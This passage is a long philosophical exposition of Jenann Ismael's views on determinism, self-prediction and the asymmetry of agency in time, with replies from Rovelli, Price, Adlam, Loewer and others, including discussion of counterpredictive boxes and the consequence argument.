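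On Ismael's account, Nora can't be wrong when she asks herself what she will decide, because whatever she decides is the answer. She can still be wrong about what she will do, just as a gambler who has decided to stop may keep gambling. The account also suggests an answer to the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's question of how "I'm going to be sick" differs from "I'm going to go for a walk". The second expresses an intention, which Ismael treats as a prediction that helps to make itself true.

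In *Comment on Jenann Ismael's "The Open Universe"*, Rovelli is unimpressed by the unanswerable question. To program a computer to answer it truthfully, we would have to tell it to print "no" if it prints "yes" and "yes" if it prints "no", and nothing can follow such instructions. Rovelli thinks the link between knowledge and action matters whether or not it leads to a paradox, and Ismael agrees.

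### A box that does the opposite

Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with a green light and a red light. Someone types in a prediction of which light will flash, and the box flashes the other one. Anyone who can write a short computer program can make a counterpredictive device like this.

| Type of box | If the prediction is "green" | If the prediction is "red" | Correct predictions |
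|---|---|---|---|
| Always green | green | green | "green" |
| Always red | red | red | "red" |
| Obedient | green | red | both |
| Contrary | red | green | neither |

The first two boxes involve no interference, so a predictor can fail there only through ignorance or a mistake. The obedient box shows positive interference, and the contrary box shows negative interference. A bystander who knows what somebody else has typed can predict all four.

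Suppose Laplace's all-knowing intelligence has to type its prediction into the contrary box. If it is about to type "green", it can work out that the box will flash red. But if it types "red" instead, the box will flash green. The prediction is one of the causes of the flash, so further calculation only moves the intelligence from one wrong answer to the other.

Versions of this puzzle go back to 1950, when Karl Popper argued that no physical predictor can fully predict its own future states. According to Takács, in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, Popper based the argument on Gödel's first incompleteness theorem and took it to suggest that even a universe governed by classical physics is indeterministic. In the 1960s Donald MacKay applied the idea to people. In 1965 Michael Scriven considered a person or robot that wants to prove predictions wrong. In one of Scriven's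 versions, nobody reveals the prediction, and the person works it out from the same information as the predictor, so the result depends on who can calculate faster. Ismael uses the version with a revealed prediction because speed makes no difference there.

MacKay supposed that the brain is as mechanical as clockwork and that a computer can read its state without disturbing it. In Takács's adaptation, a man called Peter uses such a computer on himself. The laws *L* and his brain state *S* imply that he will do *P*. When he reads this on the screen, his brain changes to state *S′*, and *L* and *S′* may imply that he will do something else. Takács concludes that Peter can never be certain in advance of what he will do. The argument seems to show only that a prediction may no longer hold once Peter reads it. If he badly wants paella and the computer predicts that he will order it, he will still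 order it after reading the prediction, even though his brain has changed.

### Why the box doesn't refute determinism

We can set out the argument against determinism as follows:

1. Someone could build a contrary box in a deterministic world.
2. In such a world, the laws and the complete state at an early time fix what the box will do.
3. A system inside the world could know the laws and that complete state, and so predict correctly what the box will do.
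4. It could type its prediction into the box.
5. The box would then do the opposite, so the prediction would be both right and wrong.

Ismael accepts the first two premises and rejects the third. Even in Newton's physics, no list of past events determines what happens a second from now. Newton's laws allow a world that contains everything on the list and an additional massive body, whose pull changes what happens next. A predictor therefore has to know that its list is complete, and it can't learn this by adding events to the list. In relativity, the missing data include events outside the predictor's past light cone.

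Rovelli points out that the argument from relativity wouldn't work inside a perfectly isolated container or in a suitably closed universe, where the past of a point can include enough to determine its future. But the third premise also has a simpler flaw. If 0 stands for green and 1 for red, the contrary box flashes 1 − *p* when someone types in the prediction *p*. A correct prediction would need *p* = 1 − *p*, which holds only when *p* is ½, and ½ stands for neither color, so even a predictor with complete information has no correct prediction to type.

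This is compatible with determinism. In the one history that the laws and the initial state allow, the predictor types the wrong colour or nothing at all, or the box breaks. The predictor is a physical system too, so the initial state fixes its mistake along with everything else.

Ismael wants to rule out perfect predictors because they would create the same difficulties as time travel. John Earman described a rocket that fires a probe into its own past unless a safety switch is on, and a sensor turns the switch on if it detects the probe returning. The rocket can have a consistent history only if something goes wrong, and the initial conditions would have to guarantee that it did. Ismael argues that a deterministic world without time travel shouldn't need such coincidences. She is right about predictors that can never be wrong, but a well-informed predictor that can be wrong needs no coincidence.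 It will mispredict the contrary box every time, even if all its parts work.

Takács holds that the paradox refutes what Popper called scientific determinism, which includes the claim that every event is predictable in principle. The conclusion follows on that definition, at least for predictors inside the world. The paradox doesn't affect determinism itself, which is not a claim about prediction.

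Philosophers also disagree about whether a predictor outside the universe would do better than one inside it. Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers argued in 2010 that it would, because the box could never learn the prediction. Victor Gijsbers replied in 2023 that the predictor's location is irrelevant, because if the box can run the same calculation as the predictor, it can work out the prediction for itself and do the opposite. Gijsbers compares this with Alan Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop.

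The reply seems too strong if the box has a deadline. Suppose it has to flash at noon and flashes green if it hasn't finished calculating. An outside predictor with more time could follow the box's workings step by step and see that it will run out of time and flash green. Gijsbers's argument therefore applies only to predictions that the box can work out before it has to act.

### A limit that doesn't depend on the laws

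*Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) proves a more general result. Let *u* be a complete history of the universe consistent with its laws. An inference device has a setup *χ*(*u*), such as the program someone loads into it, and gives an answer *Y*(*u*), which is 1 for yes and −1 for no. Both are functions of *u* because the device is part of the universe.

Suppose we want the device to find out a quantity *Γ*(*u*), such as the height of tomorrow's tide. It succeeds if, for every possible value *K*, we can set it up so that its answer to "Is *Γ* equal to *K*?" is always right. In every history with that setup, *Y*(*u*) must be 1 if *Γ*(*u*) = *K* and −1 otherwise.

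Now let *Γ* be the device's own answer, *Y*, and let *K* be −1. The device has to answer 1 if its answer is −1, and −1 if its answer is 1. This means that

*Y*(*u*) = −*Y*(*u*),

which is impossible, because *Y* is never zero. So for every device there is at least one quantity that it can't infer. This is the question about the word "no" in general form.

The proof doesn't rely on chaos, quantum mechanics or limits on computing power. It also doesn't depend on the order of events, so it applies to devices that observe or remember as well as to those that predict. Wolpert concludes that Laplace was wrong "in a limited sense", even about a classical universe without chaos.

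*Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) explains why Laplace's intelligence couldn't infer everything even with the help of a second intelligence, built to infer the quantity that the first can't infer, and an overseer to choose between them. The three together are also an inference device, so there is some quantity that they can't infer.

Two devices also can't always predict each other correctly. Suppose we ask the robot Alice whether Bob's answer will be yes, and ask the robot Bob whether Alice's answer will be no. Only one of them can be right, just as only one player can win a round of Matching Pennies. So if people can set up the two robots independently, the robots can't both reliably predict each other.

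Wolpert's result rules out very little knowledge. A device that can't infer its own answer might still predict every tide for a century, and a second device might infer the first one's answer. In the proof, *Y* has a definite value in every history. The theorem therefore limits what a device can infer about the universe, without implying that any part of the universe is indefinite.

### The chess program's first move

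Two chess players can both see the whole board, so they have the same information about the position. Ismael points out that they should still have different expectations about the game. Black has to predict White's moves, perhaps from how White has played before, but decides its own moves.

Suppose a deterministic program playing White can make move A or move B, and Black has two possible replies to each. The program scores the four positions that could result, with higher scores better for White.

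| White's move | Black's first possible reply | Black's second possible reply | Worst result for White |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | −1 | −1 |
| B | +1 | 0 | 0 |

The program assumes that Black will choose the reply that is worst for White, so it plays B. If another copy faces the same position in a different game, the program can do the same calculation and correctly predict that the copy will play B. In its own game, White's move depends on the program's own decision, so it can finish predicting the move only by scoring the options and choosing one, which is making the decision. Its later moves depend on Black's replies, which depend on its earlier moves, so in Ismael's description it has to decide and wait, then decide and wait again.

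Rovelli says the future is literally open for such a program. He means the program's representation of the game contains several possible continuations, four in this example, and the program examines them before it moves. This doesn't require randomness. The program would play B every time it faced this position, but it finds B only by considering A as well.

Ismael adds that, when the program reaches its own move, several answers are consistent and none of them would be false. This is true if we consider only the rules of chess and what the program has worked out so far, but the program's scoring method is consistent with only one answer.

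The program could also run a copy of itself on its own position before moving. The copy would report B, and the program would then play B. This saves no computation, because the copy has to go through the whole decision itself. The physicist Seth Lloyd has argued that there is generally no easier way to find out what one will decide than to decide, and that this explains why people think they are free. Ismael objects that even a quick method wouldn't solve the problem, because an agent who learned the result could use it as a reason to do something else. An ordinary chess program can't do this, since its move depends only on the board, so the example shows how a decision can complete a forecast but not how an agent can overturn one.

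*On Explaining Temporally Asymmetric Experiences* (Braddon-Mitchell and Miller, 2023) argues that a finite machine can't predict itself in complete detail, for much the same reason that Emmy couldn't hold a complete model of her world. If the machine's predictions could affect the rest of it, it would also have to model the part that made them, then the part doing that modeling, and so on without end.

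### Whether the future is open or only unknown

Everything so far could be true even if the future were open only in the sense that agents can't know all of it. Ismael claims more. She starts from Roger Penrose's observation that the future seems special because we can affect it, not because it is hard to guess. If a dune blocks Nora's view of the beach from the fork, the beach is still there to be known. Her choice isn't there for her to discover in the same way, because her thinking helps produce it.

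A person who is deliberating can't confine the uncertainty to her own mind, because her choice moves her body and her body leaves footprints. Price imagines observers as angels who never act on the world, so a description could leave out their thoughts without changing anything else. Ismael uses this contrast to argue that while a person deliberates, the world itself is still unfolding, not just her experience of it. Ismael doesn't mean that time itself flows or that the universe as a whole is coming into being, and she accepts that the block universe, considered from outside, simply is.

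Zijian Zhu objects that Ismael moves without justification from "instability of representations to representations of instability". Nora might think at 2:29 that she will be on the beach at 3:00, and at 2:30 that she will be in the village instead. For Zhu, both thoughts could still be about one fixed fact, which is where she will be at 3:00.

Ismael replies by comparing two people who keep changing their minds. A detective suspects a robber, then the husband, then the butler. A patient wavers between a lifetime of medicine and a risky operation. The detective's suspicions don't affect who committed the crime, but whether the patient has the operation depends on what the patient decides.

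This shows a difference between the two cases that Zhu's question leaves out, but it doesn't show that the fact about the operation is unstable. A footprint depends on a foot, yet both are definite. The operation can likewise depend on the patient's thoughts the night before and still exist at its own date in the block universe. Ismael says that stability, in her sense, is a relation between an event and an act of representing it, and that "the objective facts are the objective facts". Her account supports the claim that the operation isn't settled independently of the patient's deliberation. Her statement that the universe is incomplete for us seems to go further, unless it just repeats that claim.

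Zhu worries that the past would be unstable too, because records of it appear and disappear. Ismael answers that a past event counts as recorded if any physically possible process could recover it from the present state of the world, whether or not anyone does. This answer relies on the thermodynamic gradient, since interference alone doesn't distinguish the past from the future.

Braddon-Mitchell and Miller raise a different problem: processes other than deliberation can predict a decision. In their example, Pippa works in Michigan and, after gathering a lot of information, is deliberating about whether to take a job in Hong Kong. Her friend Janet thinks she is bound to stay, but doesn't tell her. During a break, Pippa comes to think the same, for the same reasons. She then goes back to deliberating and decides to stay, and neither prediction affects her decision. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller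 suggest that one part of a mind can deliberate while another predicts the result, as long as the prediction doesn't feed back into the deliberation. If people can predict their own decisions in this way, it isn't obvious why the future should feel so open to them.

They also ask what Ismael means when she denies that openness is "merely epistemic". If she means that the laws of nature rule out certain predictions, they doubt that this helps explain experience, because nobody could have made those predictions in practice. This objection seems right about information from outside the past light cone, but it is less damaging to the argument from interference, since people come across self-defeating predictions in everyday life.

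Ismael agrees that Janet can predict Pippa, and that Pippa can predict herself. Ismael's own husband can predict what she will order in a restaurant. She replies that the prediction has to fit the action, not the other way round. An agent can act on any information she has, including a prediction of what she will do, so other people may have to keep their predictions secret for them to come true.

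A prediction of Pippa's choice has to fit her choice, but that can't be what makes her future open, because a forecast of an eclipse also has to fit the eclipse. Unlike an eclipse, Pippa can defy a prediction that is revealed to her, but so can the contrary box, which doesn't decide anything. Pippa differs from the box because she can take a prediction into account without having to defy it. If Janet told her she was bound to stay, she might go to Hong Kong out of annoyance, or she might stay because Michigan still seemed better.

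This seems to be the best version of Ismael's claim, and it doesn't require Pippa's decision to be unpredictable. She can be almost certain that she will stay in Michigan, and her reasons for staying can still be what keeps her there. Her need to deliberate is a fact about how her decision comes about, not merely a gap in her knowledge, because filling the gap wouldn't make deliberation unnecessary. This fact is compatible with there being only one future.

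## Why action reaches the future and not the past

At the fork, Nora thinks she can decide whether there will be footprints on the beach at three o'clock, but not what she had for breakfast. People can affect only the future, and Ismael calls this asymmetry the practical arrow. It is puzzling because the basic laws of physics are symmetric in time. If they are also deterministic, Nora's turn to the left follows from the state of the world tonight just as it follows from the state of the world this morning. Tomkow and Vihvelin accept that if the world had been different in any respect at any time, it would have been different in some respect at every earlier and later moment. So if Nora had gone right, something about this morning would have been different. An explanation of the practical arrow has to show why that doesn't give her control over this morning.

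Defining causes as coming before their effects wouldn't explain why nobody can use a present act to arrange an earlier event. The philosopher Barry Loewer, in *Counterfactuals and the second law*, looks for an explanation in physics. His account builds on David Albert's, and it is easier to follow once we see why David Lewis's earlier attempt failed.

### Nixon's button

Lewis held that the sentence "If Nixon had pushed the button, there would have been a nuclear war" is true if war follows in the worlds most similar to ours in which Nixon pushes the button. A world is more similar to ours if it has fewer and smaller violations of our laws, which Lewis called miracles, and if it matches our history exactly over a larger region. A small miracle in Nixon's brain is enough for a world to depart from ours. It would need an enormous miracle to rejoin ours afterwards, because within a second the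 traces of the push would fill a sphere about 300,000 kilometres in radius, and the miracle would have to erase them all. The most similar worlds therefore share our past but not our future. Lewis didn't mention past or future in his rules for similarity, so he seemed to have derived the asymmetry.

Adam Elga, developing a point of Albert's, found a world that defeats this argument. He starts with our world a few moments after Nixon left the button alone, changes a few particles so that Nixon had his finger on it, and uses the laws to work backwards. Only an extremely precise arrangement of particles leads back to our own past, so even this small change makes the calculation lead back to a state of high entropy. In the resulting world, scattered particles drift together by coincidence to form a Nixon pushing the button. A small miracle then makes everything match our world forever after,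 with no war and with "records" of a past that never happened. By Lewis's rules, this world is at least as similar to ours as one in which war breaks out.

Elga's world violates the past hypothesis, the assumption that the universe began with very low entropy. In *Time and Chance*, Albert counts that hypothesis as a fundamental law of nature, though not one about how things move. If he is right, Elga's world breaks a law and is no longer a serious competitor. But Loewer suspects that some freak worlds begin with low entropy and still contain no traces of Nixon's push. They are extremely improbable, but on Lewis's account even one of them would make the sentence about Nixon false. Loewer therefore replaces similarity with probability.

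### The Albert-Loewer account of control

Let *M* be the macrostate of the world while Nora hesitates, including the macrostate of her brain. As in Rovelli's account of choice, *M* leaves open which way she will go. Loewer treats a decision *D* as an event in her brain that is too small to show up in *M*. On his account, "If Nora decided *D*, the probability of *B* would be *x*" is true when

*P*(*B* | *M* and *D*) = *x*,

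where *P* is the probability that follows from the dynamical laws, the statistical postulate and the past hypothesis. Suppose that it gives these values:

| Event | If Nora decides to go left | If Nora decides to go right |
|---|---|---|
| There are fresh footprints on the beach at 3:00 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Nora is in the village at 3:00 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| It rained last night | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The rain has the same probability in both columns because *M* includes puddles and wet leaves, which together with the past hypothesis already make the rain almost certain. Nora's decision doesn't change *M*. There is no matching hypothesis about the far future, so the large-scale histories compatible with *M* branch much more towards the future than towards the past. Nora's body also magnifies small differences. A few nerve cells determine which way her legs go, and her legs make the footprints. Loewer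 notes that this part of the explanation depends on biology as well as on statistical mechanics. He also assumes that people directly control their decisions, and allows that this may be a fiction if determinism is true.

Nora's decision does correlate with differences in the microscopic past. If she goes left, the exact state of the world this morning must have been one that leads to her going left. Loewer replies that people control something only if their deciding that it be so correlates with its being so, and they have good reason to believe that it does. Nora doesn't know which molecules would have been in different places this morning, so she can't aim at any particular arrangement of them.

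Events that left no records raise another difficulty. Suppose Atlantis existed and sank without leaving any macroscopic trace. Given *M*, the probability that it existed is very low, and remains so if Nora lifts a finger. Loewer denies that she could therefore erase Atlantis from history by lifting a finger, because the probability is equally low if she keeps her hand still, so her choice makes no difference. That seems right about control, since control depends on a comparison between options. But the account still implies that if Nora lifted a finger, Atlantis would probably never have existed, which is false if it did exist. Loewer's conditionals seem to be a better guide to what people can control than to what would have happened.

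### Decisions that are signs of the past

The hardest cases for this account are decisions correlated with a large-scale past event that has left no macroscopic record. Elga and Mathias Frisch have both proposed cases in which special conditions make past events depend on present acts. In a simple case of this kind, Nora comes to the fork twice every afternoon and takes each path once. From habit, she usually visits the village first and the beach second. Today she can't remember whether she has been to the village, and the only trace of an earlier visit is a microscopic detail in her brain that tips her toward one path or the other.

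Over 50 afternoons, she comes to the fork 100 times. If she follows her habit on 45 of those afternoons and visits the beach first on the other 5, she turns left 50 times and right 50 times. Of the left turns, 45 come after a trip to the village, while none of the right turns do. By Loewer's formula, the probability that she has already been to the village is 0.9 if she decides to go left and 0 if she decides to go right. It looks as though she could, by turning left, make it the case that she has already been to the village.

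Ismael (2023) writes in *Reflections on the asymmetry of causation* that Albert conceded that his account allows backward causation under the right conditions, but argued that nobody could use it to bring about past events. *Backward causation harder than it looks* argues that Albert's view seems at first to make backward causation widespread, but that he can avoid this result.

Nora's visits to the fork show why she couldn't use the correlation. Of the 100 visits, 45 come after a trip to the village. Suppose that on one visit, which could be any of the 100, she turns left because she wants to have been to the village. She would have this reason whether or not she had been there, so the probability that she has been there is only 0.45, and it would be the same if she had decided to turn right. Her left turn is no longer evidence of an earlier trip because it doesn't come from her habit. Ismael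 makes the same point in terms of interventions, which are changes that make an event independent of its usual causes. The backward dependence in Frisch's and Elga's cases disappears when the present event is an intervention.

But why should an intervention cut an event's ties with earlier events rather than later ones? Ismael points out that the interventionist framework doesn't require this. We could instead cut the event's ties with the future, vary the event, and see whether anything earlier varies with it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl concluded that the direction of cause and effect comes from how we divide up the world when we build a model. Ismael finds this incomplete. Even if we define interventions in reverse, varying a present event makes no difference to the recorded past, because the present macrostate and the past hypothesis already fix it. Without the past hypothesis,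 the effects of an intervention would run equally in both directions.

This argument seems sound for events that have left macroscopic records, such as last night's rain. Nora's trip to the village has left none, so its correlation with her turn would survive if interventions cut only the ties between her turn and the future. The correlation disappears in the example because she deliberates before she turns, and her deliberation replaces the habit. Alison Fernandes (2023), in *Time, Flies, and Why We Can't Control the Past*, similarly concludes that agents can't exploit correlations with the past once deliberation runs in one direction, and that even a defence of Albert's account has to appeal to this.

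### Effects as future records

Ismael derives the practical arrow from the same physics, but she asks what agents should expect if they do something ordinarily under their control. If Nora walks across the sand, she should expect footprints. If she drops an ice cube into warm water, she should expect it to be half melted in a few minutes. If she digs a ditch or builds a house, she will leave the same kind of traces, but they will last longer.

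Footprints are effects of a walk as well as records of it, so the effects of an act lie on the same side of it as its records, the side with higher entropy, which we call later. Nora can use this by writing her name in the sand for Omar to find. In Ismael's terms, an intelligent agent chooses her acts based on the records they will leave, and the practical arrow is another aspect of the same asymmetry that gives people records only of the past. The derivation uses only what the statistical mechanics implies about the future, given the present macrostate and the act, and doesn't assume that causes have a direction.

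In principle, Nora's act could have effects anywhere in its future light cone, but her control weakens quickly with distance and time. It is also limited to large-scale events. When she raises an arm, she raises every particle in it, but as Ismael points out, control requires feedback from the senses. Nora can see and feel where her arm is, but not where a single molecule is.

### Ramsey's ultimate contingency

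In 1929 the philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed an answer that starts from deliberation. He accepted that other people can treat a person's present acts as signs of the past. Someone who knows Nora's habit and sees her turn left can infer that she has probably been to the village. But Ramsey thought that while Nora is making up her mind, she can't infer anything about earlier events from her possible choices. She begins with a choice and works out what would follow from it. In a passage that Price quotes, Ramsey calls one's present action "an ultimate and the only ultimate contingency".

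Price and Peter Menzies developed this idea in 1993, arguing that the probabilities that matter for causation are those an agent would assign while deliberating, which can differ from an observer's. Price's example is a correlation between growing up in Berlin and craving a certain kind of doughnut later in life. An admirer who doesn't know where a woman grew up can reasonably hope that she chooses the doughnut, because that would suggest she is a Berliner. But it makes no sense for her to choose it in order to have grown up in Berlin, even if she has forgotten where she spent her childhood.

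To find out which of two correlated things causes the other, Price imagines an agent producing each of them. Suppose growing up in Berlin is correlated with a certain craving. If parents decide to raise a child in Berlin, the craving still tends to follow. But if an experimenter induces the craving in an adult, that person may have grown up anywhere, so the correlation breaks. The childhood is therefore a cause of the craving, not the reverse. In both tests the agent decides before producing the event, and Price thinks the direction of causation comes from this order.

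### Watching and acting

It is less clear how much of this depends on being an agent. In 1964 Michael Dummett imagined intelligent trees that can observe the world and talk to one another but can't intervene in it. He thought they could still have a limited concept of cause, based on explanation, and could discover that causation has a direction.

Suppose some trees can observe events but never act, and their world runs in reverse. A sapling shrinks to a pip, and an apple forms around the pip out of material in the soil. The apple begins to roll, bounces a few times, and leaps up to join a branch. Nothing in the state of the ground explains why the apple started rolling when it did. The trees would do better to explain each event by what happens after it. So even they could notice an asymmetry between past and future. But Dummett held that people can acquire their full concept of a cause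 only through experience of their own voluntary acts.

Price takes his angels from Wim Wenders's film *Wings of Desire*, in which angels listen to the thoughts of people in Berlin. In Price's version, they have no wishes about the material world and make no decisions about it. He first has each angel sit on one Berliner's shoulder and try to predict what that person will do. He then supposes that the predictions start to unsettle the Berliners in ways the angels can't foresee, so some predictions undermine themselves. This is interference in Ismael's sense, but the angels still only watch.

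Finally, Price imagines an IGNUS, an "information gathering but not utilising system", which is a mind related to its own body as an angel is to its Berliner. It can predict that its body will leave footprints if it crosses a beach, and its predictions can disturb what the body does, but it never chooses to cross the beach in order to leave footprints. Price suggests that people with severe depression may be close to this condition. An IGNUS knows about itself, encounters interference, and lives in a world where entropy rises, but it has no sense of controlling the future. Price concludes that these ingredients are not enough for agency, and that Ismael's derivation presupposes a system that also acts to bring about results.

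Ismael largely agrees. She uses "agent" in a thin sense for anything whose behaviour is part of what happens, and builds up to deliberation in stages. To deliberate, an agent must have thoughts that affect the world through its movements, and must be organised to use those effects for its own ends. She adds that people sometimes set this ability aside, as when a meditator watches thoughts pass without trying to steer them.

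### An agent placed in reverse

The more serious disagreement is about why agents can't affect the past. Price says that Ismael has explained how agents affect the future but not why they can't affect the past in the same way. In physics, an act can be evidence about the past as well as the future. Taking a walk makes later footprints likely, and having a doughnut makes a childhood in Berlin likely. According to Price, deliberation breaks the connection with the past because it comes before the act. An explanation of why agents can affect only the future therefore has to mention the direction in which they deliberate.

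Ismael replies that this direction has a physical explanation. In the model by Shrapnel and colleagues, a causal agent gives off energy as it senses and acts, so its internal processes run in the direction in which entropy rises. Evolution also favors this direction, because animals gain from using the records around them. A fox that knows what a hole in the ground means is more likely to find a rodent. In her article on causation, Ismael compares agents to the turbine in a dam. The physics of the turbine explains why it turns with the current, but we learn more by asking why turbines exist. People build them to exploit the current, and agents similarly evolved to exploit the thermodynamic gradient.

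To separate the two arrows, Price imagines agents acting in a virtual environment where entropy falls as time passes for them. Suppose Nora plays a computer game set on a beach in such an environment. Faint hollows in the sand sharpen into footprints, and then a walker arrives backwards and leaves the sand smooth. If Nora presses a key to move a rock, the rock still moves later by her own clock. The practical arrow follows her deliberation, while the game's thermodynamic arrow points the other way. Price takes this to show that the practical arrow depends on the agent's direction in time, which usually, but not always, matches the environment's.

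Ismael at first didn't see the point of this kind of example, because it puts a ready-made agent into a world from outside. Nora's brain is still in the ordinary world, where entropy rises as she thinks. If the game contained a creature made of its own simulated matter, with a memory that relied on the game's own records, it would deliberate in the opposite direction from Nora, matching its surroundings as Ismael's account predicts.

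Nora would also have trouble making decisions and acting on them on this beach. The footprints sharpen only because the simulated particles are arranged with extraordinary precision. If she moved a rock and the game then followed ordinary laws of motion, she would probably upset the arrangement, as the small change did in Elga's example, and entropy would start to rise. If the programmers forced entropy to keep falling, the prints already in the sand would fix where the walkers would step, and her rock couldn't divert them. Some of the prints might even belong to her own character and show where it was about to walk. *How do we Observe Relational Observables?* (2024) concludes from Ismael's account of interference that agents who are considering an act can't in general have reliable knowledge of their own later states, because that knowledge would usually imply something about the act.

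The example supports Price's claim that the agent's direction and the environment's can differ, and Ismael's claim that they will agree for any agent that develops inside its environment. The two claims are compatible. Price accepts that the direction in which people deliberate reflects the thermodynamic asymmetry on which they depend, and Ismael came to see more point in his emphasis after corresponding with him. Price wants to discourage people from projecting their own direction in time onto the world, and to leave room for interpretations of quantum mechanics in which influence at the smallest scale runs both ways in time. Ismael shares both aims. Her account explains why agents deliberate in the direction they do. But when a decision is correlated with an unrecorded past event, as with Nora's trip to the village, Price seems right that we also need the fact that she deliberates before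 she acts.

### Whether the arrow depends on how agents see the world

Both accounts rely on the difference between macrostates and microstates, so the arrow might seem to result from our coarse senses. Ismael accepts that some coarse description of the world would reverse the arrow. But each of its "macrostates" would be a tangle of extremely fine threads running through phase space, and an agent would need senses that responded to exactly those threads.

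She argues that animals evolved the senses they have for good reason. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith worked out when an organism benefits from responding to a cue, using the example of sea moss that can grow spikes when it detects a chemical from sea slugs. Suppose slugs are present 20 per cent of the time, and the moss loses 10 units if it has no spikes when they are present and 2 units if it grows spikes when they are absent. If it always grows spikes, it loses 1.6 units on average. If it follows a cue that is right 90 per cent of the time, it loses only 0.36, but if the cue is right half the time, it loses 1.8, which is worse than ignoring the cue and always growing spikes.

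Ismael suggests that microscopic information would rarely be worth having, since it predicts little without equally fine detail about the surroundings. Anyone who knows the macrostate usually has almost all the useful information, and collecting more takes energy. This explains why agents in our world would have senses roughly like ours. It doesn't rule out agents that rely on another coarse description, in which entropy falls as it rises in ours. Rovelli has conjectured that such a description exists in a world as complex as ours, and Ismael leaves open whether any physical system could use it.

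### Why agents share a direction

Price and Ismael each consider one agent at a time. In her commentary on Ismael, Adlam points out that the thermodynamic gradient may not guarantee that an agent keeps the same direction in time throughout life, or that agents in distant places share one. In an earlier article, *The Temporal Asymmetry of Influence Is Not Statistical* (2023), she argues that the asymmetry of influence results not only from thermodynamics but also from a requirement that the universe admit only processes that can't produce contradictions.

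Suppose Alice acts towards the future and Bob acts towards the past. At 2:00 Alice receives a card with a 0 or a 1 on it. She changes the digit to the other one and gives the card to Bob at 3:00. Bob, whose processes run towards earlier times, delivers it unchanged to Alice at 2:00. If the digit was 0 at 2:00, it is 1 at 3:00, so it must also have been 1 at 2:00. If *b* is the digit at 2:00, then *b* = 1 − *b*, which neither 0 nor 1 satisfies. The same equation ruled out correct predictions of the contrary box.

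Adlam's rule of consistent chaining prevents such loops by allowing the output of a process to serve as an input only to processes with the same direction in time. She supports the rule with the process matrix formalism, which physicists use in quantum foundations to find out which processes leave people free to choose their local actions without contradiction. Agents are processes too, so Adlam concludes that the rule applies to them.

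Ismael doubts that breaking the rule would produce a logical contradiction. The loop is inconsistent only if it is closed and deterministic, and real processes are always open to outside influences. Alice might slip on a banana peel and fail to change the digit, or a meteor might destroy the card. In 1949, John Wheeler and Richard Feynman gave this answer to paradoxes about causal loops. A world with such loops would have a consistent history but contain odd coincidences that we never see. Ismael still accepts Adlam's main conclusion, that interference leads to a single overall direction if any two processes can be linked.

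If Ismael is right, logic alone doesn't require agents to act in the same direction in time, though the absence of those coincidences is evidence that they do. Even on Adlam's stronger view, the rule requires only that the directions agree. Outputs and inputs would still fit together if every process ran the other way, so we need the thermodynamic gradient to explain why agents all act in the direction of rising entropy.

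## Whether a block universe leaves room for agency

Nora's acts can affect the future and not the past. But in a block universe the future exists as fully as the past, and there are several arguments that she can't affect either. They rely on the existence of future events, on deterministic laws and a past that nobody controls, or on what people have to believe when they deliberate.

### A future that exists already

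The argument from existence is short:

1. In a block universe, Nora's arrival on the beach at 3:00 exists.
2. Nobody can make an existing event not exist.
3. So at 2:30 Nora can do nothing about her arrival.

The physicist George Ellis would deny the first premise, since he argues that the universe grows and the future doesn't exist yet. Eternalists must accept it, but they can still reject the conclusion, because changing an event is different from affecting it. Nora changes the sand when she walks on it, because the sand is smooth before and marked after. To change her arrival in this sense, she would have to make it happen at 3:00 and then make it not have happened at 3:00. Nobody can do that on any view of time, including presentism. To affect her arrival, she only has to do something without which it wouldn't happen, such as turning left at the fork.

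The argument would also wrongly imply that Nora's parents had nothing to do with her birth, since her birth exists in the block and nobody can make it not exist. *Timeless Control*, an essay on an online forum, makes a related point about how people can control a future that physics determines. People are part of physics, so physics also controls whatever they control.

Much of the argument's appeal comes from the word "already", which wrongly suggests that the arrival has happened before 3:00. Savitt describes an older view on which for an event to exist is just for it to happen. On that view, the first premise means only that she arrives at 3:00. As Ismael puts it, only people in the future can see her arrival.

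An ancient version of the argument uses truth instead of existence. If it is true today that there will be a sea battle tomorrow, it seems impossible today that there won't be one. Ismael objects that describing things as true at a time confuses facts about that time with facts about other times. It is true in Paris that there is a lighthouse on Nora's coast, but the lighthouse doesn't depend on anything in Paris. Similarly, the truth on Monday that she will go for a walk on Saturday needn't consist in anything that happens on Monday. The argument is also invalid, because although it is necessary that if there will be a battle, there will be one, it doesn't follow that if there will be a battle, there will necessarily be one.

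### The consequence argument

Deterministic laws seem to be a bigger threat, because they connect Nora's act to events that really have happened by the time she acts. In 1983 the philosopher Peter van Inwagen turned this thought into what philosophers call the consequence argument. Jay Evans (2024), in *Architects of Our Own Experience*, sets out Ismael's reconstruction of it, which runs roughly as follows:

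1. If determinism is true, everything that will ever happen follows from the past together with the laws of nature.
2. Nobody controls the past.
3. Nobody controls the laws.
4. People's actions are among the things that follow from the past and the laws.
5. So nobody controls their own actions.

To reach the conclusion, we need a principle that if we have no control over some facts, we have no control over what follows from them. Van Inwagen called his version rule beta. Let N*p* mean that *p* is true and nobody has, or ever had, any choice about it. Rule beta lets us infer N*q* from N*p* and N(if *p* then *q*). Let *P* be the complete state of the world before Nora was born, *L* the laws, and *G* the truth that she goes left. Determinism makes it a necessary truth that if *P*, then if *L* then *G*, and nobody has a choice about necessary truths. Since nobody has a choice about *P*, we can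 infer N(if *L* then *G*). Since nobody has a choice about *L* either, we can infer N*G*.

Thomas McKay and David Johnson showed in 1996 that the rule fails on van Inwagen's original reading of N, as Hausmann (2018) recounts in *The consequence argument ungrounded*. Suppose Nora has a coin in her pocket and never tosses it. The coin doesn't land heads, and she has no choice about that, because tossing it wouldn't guarantee heads. For the same reason, she has no choice about its not landing tails. Van Inwagen's rules then imply that she has no choice about the coin landing neither heads nor tails. But she does, since she could have tossed it. Van Inwagen responded by giving N a new meaning. Since Hausmann (2025) argues in *How to Make Beta Better* that the new version of the argument is valid, the premises deserve at least as much attention as the logic.

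Ismael holds that laws are patterns in what happens, including what people do, and that they don't force events to happen. On this view, the laws are less independent of Nora than the premise about them suggests. But her walk is such a small part of the pattern that she could hardly alter the law of gravity by turning right.

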